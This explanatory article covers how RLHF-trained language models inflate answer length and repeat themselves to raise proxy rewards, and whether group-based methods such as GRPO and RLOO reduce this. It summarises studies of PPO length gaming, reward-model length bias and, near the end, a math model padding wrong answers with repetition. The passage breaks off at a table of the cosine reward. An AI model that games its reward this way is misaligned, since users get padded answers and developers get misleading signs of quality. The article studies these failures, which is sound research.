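# Length gaming and repetition in RLHF, and whether comparing several answers per prompt reduces them

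## How RLHF works and what comparing several answers means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements about which answers are better. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as with advice, explanations or summaries. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The score is only an estimate of quality, so it can rise when the answers haven't improved. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey such failures in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* and describe exploiting writing style, particularly answer length, as the most common one in text models. Answers become longer or more repetitive, which raises their score without helping the reader.

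Many newer training methods sample several answers to the same prompt and learn from the differences among them. They compare the answers in quite different ways, and some don't change what earns a high score, so comparing a padded answer with others doesn't necessarily discourage padding.

### From preferences to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference pairs, in which an annotator has marked the better of two answers to a prompt, and train a reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, which is called the policy at this stage.

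The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$ and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives the form that reward models use:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

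Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that annotators should pick the leading answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices likely, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so a score of 4 means little on its own.

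The annotator records which answer is better, but not why. If annotators picked the longer answer more often, whatever their reasons, then giving length a positive weight lowers the reward model's loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators favor longer answers because complex answers are hard to evaluate and length looks like thoroughness. A reward model has a length bias if it scores longer answers higher than shorter ones of equal quality.

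The reward model learns from pairs of answers, but once trained, it scores each answer separately. It is called a pointwise reward because it takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number.

### The policy update and the KL penalty

During reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is a proxy reward, because it only approximates the quality that the developers want. They also do not let the policy chase it without limit. The standard objective is

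$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that copy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write the same objective as a reward with the charge already taken off:

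$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer, the KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ takes about 0.3 points off that answer's score, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The penalty is needed because reward models have gaps. Lambert warns in *Lecture 3* of his RLHF course that without it, the policy can find outputs that score well but are degenerate or repetitive.

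The KL penalty, though, depends on distance from the starting model and does not directly penalize length. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Padding therefore adds little to the penalty if the starting model would have been about as likely as the trained model to write it at that point. The KL penalty should therefore limit strange text better than long-winded text.

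### The advantage, with a critic or with a group

A raw score is a poor guide to an update. On a hard prompt 0.6 may be excellent, and on an easy one it may be the worst score the policy ever gets. Training therefore subtracts a baseline, the score that one would expect for this prompt, and works with the remainder, the advantage $A$. The update follows

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

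A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size sets how hard the update pushes. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of the update, provided that the baseline does not depend on the answer under evaluation. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so a push of equal strength on every answer cancels out:

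$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

The baseline makes training steadier by reducing noise, but it doesn't change the goal, so a reward that favours long answers still favours them.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm in RLHF, takes its baseline from a critic. This is another trained model, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest form

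$$A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction, and $G_t$ is the reward that actually followed. PPO implementations usually blend predictions over several steps, a technique that goes by the name of generalized advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

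For language models $\gamma$ is normally 1. Setting $\lambda = 1$ then gives back the simple form, and smaller values lean more on the critic, which reduces noise and lets in the critic's errors. PPO also limits each update. It computes the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of a token and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

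so that a token which has already moved far enough in the desired direction receives no further push. All this is expensive. PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the frozen copy, the reward model and the critic.

Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), an older algorithm, uses the same advantage, $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$, without the clipping. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter article on training algorithms, describes A2C as a special case of PPO. PPO reduces to A2C on the first gradient step after sampling, when the new and old probabilities are identical, so their ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect.

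The other way to get a baseline is to sample more answers. Early RLHF commonly trained on a single answer per prompt in each batch, as Interconnects recalls. With $K$ answers to the same prompt, a group, the scores of the group can show what to expect, and the critic becomes unnecessary. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues adapted to RLHF from earlier work, compares each score with the average of the others:

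$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Leaving the answer's own score out keeps the baseline independent of the answer, as the cancellation above requires. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the mean of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula as

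$$A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Lambert illustrates RLOO with four scores for one prompt. The last column adds what GRPO makes of the same scores.

| Answer | Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.33 | +1.39 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.33 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.07 | −0.28 |

The two columns agree up to a constant factor, as they would for any single group, because the RLOO advantage equals $\frac{K}{K-1}$ times the distance from the group mean. Across prompts the factor varies, because GRPO divides that distance by each group's standard deviation. If a group's scores are 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499, GRPO gives the best and worst answers advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, slightly larger than those in the table, although the scores are almost the same. *When Rewards Depend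 on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers per prompt, the division leaves only the sign of the difference. Small quirks of a reward model can therefore produce full-sized updates on prompts where the answers are otherwise equally good.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds the KL penalty to the loss, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward. Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, so the rule for averaging the loss over tokens and answers (loss aggregation) also affects how much weight long and short answers get.

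### Three meanings of "comparing answers"

RLOO and GRPO compare answers only through their scores. The reward model scores each answer alone (a pointwise reward), and the algorithm then subtracts a group baseline computed from those scores. No model or person reads two answers side by side. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative, argues that a judge has trouble scoring answers consistently within a group when it never sees the other answers.

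A pairwise reward works differently. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, defines pairwise reward modelling as the joint evaluation of two candidates under the same condition, with a relative preference as the output. For text, the judge is typically a language model with instructions on what to look for. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) the judge must pick one of two answers and may not declare a tie. It sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour a position, and the pair counts as a tie only if the two verdicts conflict. An answer's reward can then be the share of its rivals that it beats:

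$$w_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\,[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

These shares can replace the scores $r_i$ in the GRPO formula, so a group baseline and a pairwise reward can be used together. Many systems with a pairwise reward also use a group baseline. For length, the new element is the judge, which compares a padded answer directly with a plain one. It might detect the padding, or it might have a length bias of its own.

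Computing pairwise rewards for eight answers takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders, while pointwise scoring takes eight evaluations. *Tournament-GRPO* reduces this work by having answers compete in small groups over several rounds, so the work grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than its square.

When answers in a group are compared with each other, every comparison produces one win, so the average win rate within the group is always one half, however good or bad the answers are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* concludes that a reward based on these wins cannot change the expected total that training nominally maximises, even though GRPO still produces updates from it. The average within-group win rate therefore cannot show whether a policy is improving, which requires a comparison with something outside the group.

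*Pref-GRPO* (2025), again on images, includes a hybrid variant that converts pointwise scores into win shares. The four scores in the table would become 1, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, which keeps the ranking but discards the margins. No judge compares the answers, so an answer that scored highest because of its length still ranks first. The variant is easy to misclassify, but for length bias it belongs with the group baselines.

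The remaining meaning concerns length alone. A relative length penalty leaves the judging of quality as it is and charges an answer for being longer than its neighbours in the group. In a simple form

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\,\frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{s_\ell}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the answer's length in tokens, $\bar{\ell}$ and $s_\ell$ are the mean and the spread of lengths in the group, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The division by the spread matters more than it may seem to. Without it, the term $\lambda\bar{\ell}$ would be the same for every answer in the group, the group baseline would cancel it, and an ordinary charge per token would remain. The reasoning model Kimi k1.5 has a penalty in this spirit. As Interconnects describes it, the reward favours shorter answers over longer ones among the correct ones and explicitly penalises long answers that are wrong.

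Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also learns from pairs and fits none of these descriptions. It skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss looks like the Bradley-Terry loss with log-probability ratios in place of scores. Standard DPO trains on pairs from a dataset fixed before training, rather than sampling new answers from the changing policy and comparing them. Evidence about DPO therefore supports few conclusions about group methods, and vice versa.

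### Longer, padded, or repetitive

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the true quality must fall. The broader definition suits length gaming better, because padding often leaves an answer about as useful but slower to read.

Length inflation is the neutral term for any growth in answer length during training, whatever the cause. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router. Before training, the model's answer is to hold the reset button for ten seconds. After training, the answer adds that a reset erases the network name and password, and that the user should write these down first. The new answer is more than twice as long, and it is better, because a user who followed the short version might have lost the connection for an evening.

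Length gaming is length inflation that amounts to reward hacking. Answers grow longer and score higher, but independent judges see no gain in quality. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Early in training, the model answers "about six minutes". Later, it praises the question, remarks that eggs are a versatile food, gives the six minutes, lists factors that may affect cooking and closes with a summary. If the reward model scores the later answer higher, training rewards the model for adding text the user doesn't need.

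Repetition means repeated words, phrases or arguments that add length or raise the score without adding content. For example, an answer might recommend cooling an egg in cold water, then running it under the cold tap, then chilling it to stop the cooking, which is the same advice three times. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes the extreme form, in which a model produces identical sequences of tokens in cycles. Repetition can be a way to game length, but it also occurs without a reward model. The same paper finds several distinct mechanisms behind it, and *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the procedure for choosing each next token strongly affects it. A looping answer alone therefore doesn't prove reward hacking. It would help to know whether the starting model looped as often and whether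 deleting the repeats lowers the score.

### How researchers measure them

The usual way to check whether longer answers are better is to measure a win rate, which is how often an independent judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer for the same prompt. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model and returns the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If length and proxy reward rise during training while the win rate stays flat or falls, the natural interpretation is length gaming. In the router case, the win rate should rise too.

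This works only if the judge does not share the reward model's weakness, because a judge biased towards length can make length gaming look like progress. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) calls a metric length gameable if telling a model to be more or less verbose significantly changes its result. The original AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for their length.

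The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answer if both answers were equally long. A logistic regression predicts the judge's verdicts from which model answered, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected win rate is the average prediction when the length difference is set to zero.

The correction can penalize useful length as well as padding. If a model wins mostly where it writes more, and it writes more because it has more to say, the regression can attribute part of its deserved credit to length. The router answer would lose credit this way. It is safest to read both win rates together with the average length, and to be wary of any claim that rests on only one win rate.

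For repetition, a common measure counts n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, and reports the share that are not new:

$$\text{repetition}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The sentence "drain the pasta and then add the sauce and then drain the pasta" has 13 words and 12 two-word runs. Nine of those runs are distinct, so the n-gram repetition rate is 25%. The longest repeated substring is the longest stretch that occurs at least twice, here "drain the pasta". Its length divided by the length of the text is 3/13, or about 23%. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) uses this ratio to check whether a model that earns reward for length is filling its mathematical solutions with copied text. The n-gram rate responds to many short repeats scattered through a text, whereas the substring ratio detects a single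 copied paragraph.

Both measures can mislead when answers are getting longer. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* recounts that in natural language the longest repeat grows with the text, so a raw count of repeated tokens can rise without any decline in the writing. Comparing texts of similar length avoids this. Rewording is a harder problem. The three versions of the cold-water advice share almost no phrases, so neither measure would register them as repetition. Catching a repeated argument still takes a reader or a judge model that looks for it.

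## PPO with a reward for length alone

Answers usually get longer when PPO trains a policy on a learned reward. Researchers had noticed this for years and mostly dismissed it as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's apparent success came from length. They checked how much of the reward gain remained among answers of similar length, then ran PPO again with a reward based only on token count.

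### Where the reward gain came from

The experiments used three datasets of preferences about helpful answers. WebGPT contains 19,600 examples in which people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD uses no raters. A language model writes both answers, using a prompt for something like an unhelpful reply to produce the rejected one. For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then a policy, both based on 7-billion-parameter Llama models.

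| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't merely reflect that some questions need longer answers. Generation stopped at 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer after PPO must have hit the limit, and the Stack lengths understate the growth.

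For the last row, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket:

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{start}}\right)$$

Suppose answers of about 100 tokens score 0.1 and answers of about 200 tokens score 0.9, both before and after training. A policy that moves from the shorter answers to the longer ones raises its reward by 0.8, but its non-length reward gain (NRG) is zero. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 and the NRG was 0.02. This NRG is unreliable because few length buckets held answers from both before and after training. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and 15% of the gain was then unrelated to length.

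This calculation doesn't separate padding from useful detail, since longer answers might score higher because they contain more information. The paper's sample answers include both. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the answer was seven sentences long and discussed medical conditions and medication before concluding that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model answered paper cups and plastic cups, while the much longer answer after PPO correctly gave iron and aluminium nails.

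### The length-only run

In the control experiment, Singhal and colleagues kept PPO and replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 100 tokens, the average before training, gets a reward of 0.64, and an answer of 156 tokens gets the maximum of 1. The reward falls beyond the target, so an answer of 230 tokens would get only 0.53. The reward doesn't depend on the question or on which words the answer contains.

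AlpacaFarm, a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, compared answers to 500 held-out prompts. All the win rates below are against the starting model, so 50% would mean no improvement. None of them compares length-only PPO directly with standard PPO.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
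| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the gaps between the first two rows could be due to chance. In this judge's comparisons, a reward model trained on thousands of preferences did no better than a reward based only on token count.

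A bias toward long answers in the judge may be enough to explain the results on Stack, where picking the longest of eight answers did about as well as length-only PPO. It isn't enough on WebGPT and RLCD, where picking the longest of eight did no better than chance, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only PPO. On those two datasets, training on length must have changed something else about the answers.

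Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is the reason, since it probably penalizes repetition more than descriptive text of the same length. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became longer and won less often, which fits this explanation. They didn't test it further. They also sampled answers with a setting that discourages repeated tokens, so the experiment reveals little about how much repetition training produces.

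### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues then tried seven interventions. Four of them changed PPO:

- They tripled the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They dropped answers above a length threshold from training and put other answers from the batch in their place.
- They added $(1-\mathrm{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $N$ was roughly the average length before training and $\sigma$ a running standard deviation of the reward. Answers longer than $N$ lose reward, and shorter ones gain it.
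- They rescaled rewards by a running mean and standard deviation.

The other three methods changed the reward model's training data. Balancing removed pairs until the longer answer won half the time at every length difference. Random pairing added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. Truncation kept about half of the pairs, selected by how confidently an earlier reward model had ranked them.

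The next table gives average tokens and the win rate, this time against standard PPO. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from 50%.

| Intervention | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45%* | 250, 45%* | 97, 43%* |
| Dropping long answers | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44%* |
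| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46%* | 82, 41%* |
| Balanced data | no result | 148, 57%* | 82, 44%* |
| Random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58%* | 112, 44%* |
| Truncation | 141, 44%* | 244, 44%* | 97, 50% |

"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. The WebGPT column contains some of the best evidence of length gaming in the paper. With reward scaling, the answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230. The longer answers scored higher with the reward model, but the judge found the two sets about equally good in a direct comparison.

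No intervention worked on all three datasets. The changes to PPO did not alter the reward model, so longer answers were still the easiest way to raise the score. Even where these changes shortened the answers, length accounted for about the same share of the reward gain as before. When a penalty cancelled most of the benefit of length, the policy often did not improve in other ways, and training stalled.

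Changing the data helped only if the reward model could learn something other than length, as it could on Stack. Balancing the data there cut the reward model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09, and the model still ranked 62% of pairs correctly. The policy trained with it beat standard PPO and wrote shorter answers than the starting model. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model ranked 53% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62.

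### How a reward model comes to favour length

The usual explanation begins with the raters. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states that people disproportionately favour longer answers, but does not measure this separately from quality. In the Anthropic dialogue dataset it uses, the longer answer won 58% of the pairs and the shorter one 40%. This could be because raters prefer length itself, or because the longer answers were better more often.

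RLCD has the strongest skew of the three datasets even though nobody rated its answers, which suggests that raters can't be the whole explanation. A model told to be unhelpful probably writes less, so length correlates with a real difference in helpfulness. The direction of the skew also depends on what the preferences are about. Refusals are short and usually harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not lengthen the answers.

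Length can therefore enter the data in two ways, and balancing deals with only one of them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises an analysis of DPO by Moya and colleagues, which traces a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers, and to how closely the feature correlates with the quality that matters. Balancing removes the average difference in length, but if detailed answers are both better and longer, a reward model that learns to value detail will still give long answers higher scores. This may be what happened on RLCD. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between score and length for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, although it describes the training data as having no explicit preference for length.

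Length is easy for a reward model to detect, whereas judging accuracy or relevance requires understanding the answer. *DynaCF* (2026) uses the term shortcut learning for reliance on cues, such as length, that predict the training labels but aren't what the model should learn. Singhal and colleagues looked for this shortcut by recording, over several passes through the data, how far each chosen answer scored above the rejected one. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, which suggests that the reward model learned little from them. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in the few pairs that the model ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in those it ranked confidently but wrongly. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their standard reward model was right on 80% of pairs when the chosen answer was longer and on 59% when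 it was shorter.

A small skew in the data can then have a large effect on the policy. Imagine a reward model that can only tell which of two answers is longer. On WebGPT the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the longer answer leads by

$$d = \ln\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23$$

points. That is a modest lead, but reinforcement learning maximises the score instead of reproducing the raters' 56-to-44 split. The policy that maximises reward minus KL penalty is known exactly:

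$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model writes the short and the long answer equally often. With $\beta = 0.04$, the coefficient in these experiments, the lead multiplies the odds of the long answer by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or roughly 300, so the optimal policy would write the long answer more than 99% of the time. With the stronger penalty of 0.12, the share is still about 87%. A real run of 150 to 200 steps may not reach this optimum, and real reward models respond to more than length, but the example shows how PPO can turn a slight statistical tendency into consistent behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which is mainly about how removing one bias can push training towards another, cites earlier evidence of such amplification in RLHF.

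### When a longer answer is the right one

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object to treating length purely as noise. They argue that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic taste sharp wants a sentence or two. If so, a reward model that ignores length would misjudge answers to the first request, while a length-biased one misjudges answers to the second.

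Bu and colleagues' main evidence comes from reward models trained on WebGPT. The standard model misranked 19% of "length-sensitive" pairs and 64% of "length-neutral" ones. Balancing the data changed these error rates to 44% and 37%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59%. ODIN, which separates a length score from a quality score and discards the length score, gave similar results. They conclude that both methods remove legitimate information about length.

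The labels are misleading, however. A pair counts as length-sensitive if the chosen answer was longer and length-neutral if it was shorter, whether or not the question called for detail. A reward model that always picks the longer answer would make no errors in the first group, so any method that weakens length bias will tend to do worse there. The drop in overall accuracy is ambiguous too, because longer answers win more often in the test data as well. Zhao and colleagues make this point about their own correction, which lowered overall accuracy from 71% to 69% but brought accuracy on the two groups much closer together, at 71% and 67%.

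Bu and colleagues have better evidence from the policies. Their own reward model adds a quality score $q$ and a length score $\ell$, with a weight $w$ that depends on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

PPO with this reward produced answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the standard reward model. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new policy's answer in 37% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 28%, and called the rest ties. A judge biased towards length would have favoured the standard policy. The policy trained on balanced data averaged only 125 tokens and did worse than the standard policy, winning 25% of comparisons and losing 45%. That result is harder to interpret, since a length-biased judge could have produced it. Across questions from four online forums, people's ratings depended on length to different degrees, and the new reward model matched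 these differences more closely than the standard one or ODIN did.

The length-only run is weaker evidence than it first appears against the argument that some questions deserve longer answers. It used the same target length for every question in a dataset. If the learned reward model had been good at judging which questions deserve more detail, it should have beaten such a crude target, and it didn't. That counts against the reward models of 2023. It doesn't show that the extra text was worthless, because the judge preferred the longer answers to the starting model's, and on two datasets length alone could not explain the preference. The WebGPT interventions, where much shorter answers did about as well, are better evidence that the extra text is padding.

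### Newer reward models and verbose answers

Developers of reward models have since curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this worked by comparing a 2023 reward model, based on the DeBERTa language model, with four recent ones: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI.

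The test uses school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more or less correct. For each problem, a Llama model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184 words. It then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, in about 477 words. Accuracy is the share of problems on which a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. The test compares the concise and verbose solutions only with the incorrect one, not with each other. A reward model without length bias should be equally accurate with either.

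| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, verbose | Length correlation, all prompts | Length correlation, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long. It scored 83.7% when the correct solution was verbose because it picked the longer one, and it would presumably have picked a verbose wrong solution just as readily. The recent models could identify correct solutions but did so less reliably once these became verbose, with the Allen Institute's model falling by 25 points. Fein and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, with the older model's bias towards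 long answers replaced by a bias against them.

Errors in the rewrites could also explain the result. The researchers checked the original solutions for correctness but do not describe checking the rewrites. If the Llama model introduced mistakes while adding explanation, a good reward model should lower the score.

They also tried to remove the bias directly. They took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for verbose and concise solutions, and deleted that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to 46.6%, so it had depended almost entirely on length. Accuracy rose to 75.5% for the Allen Institute's model and 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, which supports the idea that these two models had penalized verbosity. It doesn't prove it, because the same Llama model wrote the verbose solutions that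 defined the direction, so the direction would also include any other trait of that model's rewrites.

The last two columns give reason to doubt that the recent models are biased towards short answers in general. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, all five models' scores rise with length when answers to all prompts are pooled. Part of this may be harmless, since some prompts call for longer answers than others. Comparing 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt removes the differences between prompts, and the correlations shrink to between −0.06 and 0.17. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The gap is large, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers differ.

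For training with groups, the correlation between length and score within a prompt matters most, because subtracting a group's average score removes whatever all its answers have in common. Fein and colleagues applied a length correction from Huang and colleagues (2025) to the AlpacaEval answers, and the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and for four of the five reward models the corrected scores tended to be higher for shorter answers.

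## Repetition when the reward favours long answers

The clearest evidence on repetition comes from research on mathematical reasoning, not from the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used PPO with a reward that penalised wrong answers less if they were longer. With enough training, the model began repeating itself to lengthen its answers to hard questions instead of learning to solve them.

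The experiment used a fixed rule to compare the model's final answer with the known solution, and a formula to combine correctness and length into a score, with no learned reward model. It therefore shows what a policy does when the reward favours length, whatever the reason, but does not measure how often a learned reward model favours length.

### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long solutions in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview tries several approaches, backtracks and checks its own results. They then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

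Their first reward was simply one point for a correct answer. Answers grew anyway, until many reached the length limit before giving a result, and training accuracy at one point fell almost to zero. To control the growth, the researchers made the reward depend on length:

$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer, $r_0$ the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward as the length approaches the limit $L_{\max}$. For correct answers the reward fell from 2 to 1 as they got longer. For wrong answers it rose from −10 to 0. An answer that hit the limit got −10. With the limit of 14,336 generated tokens, the formula gives these values:

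| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

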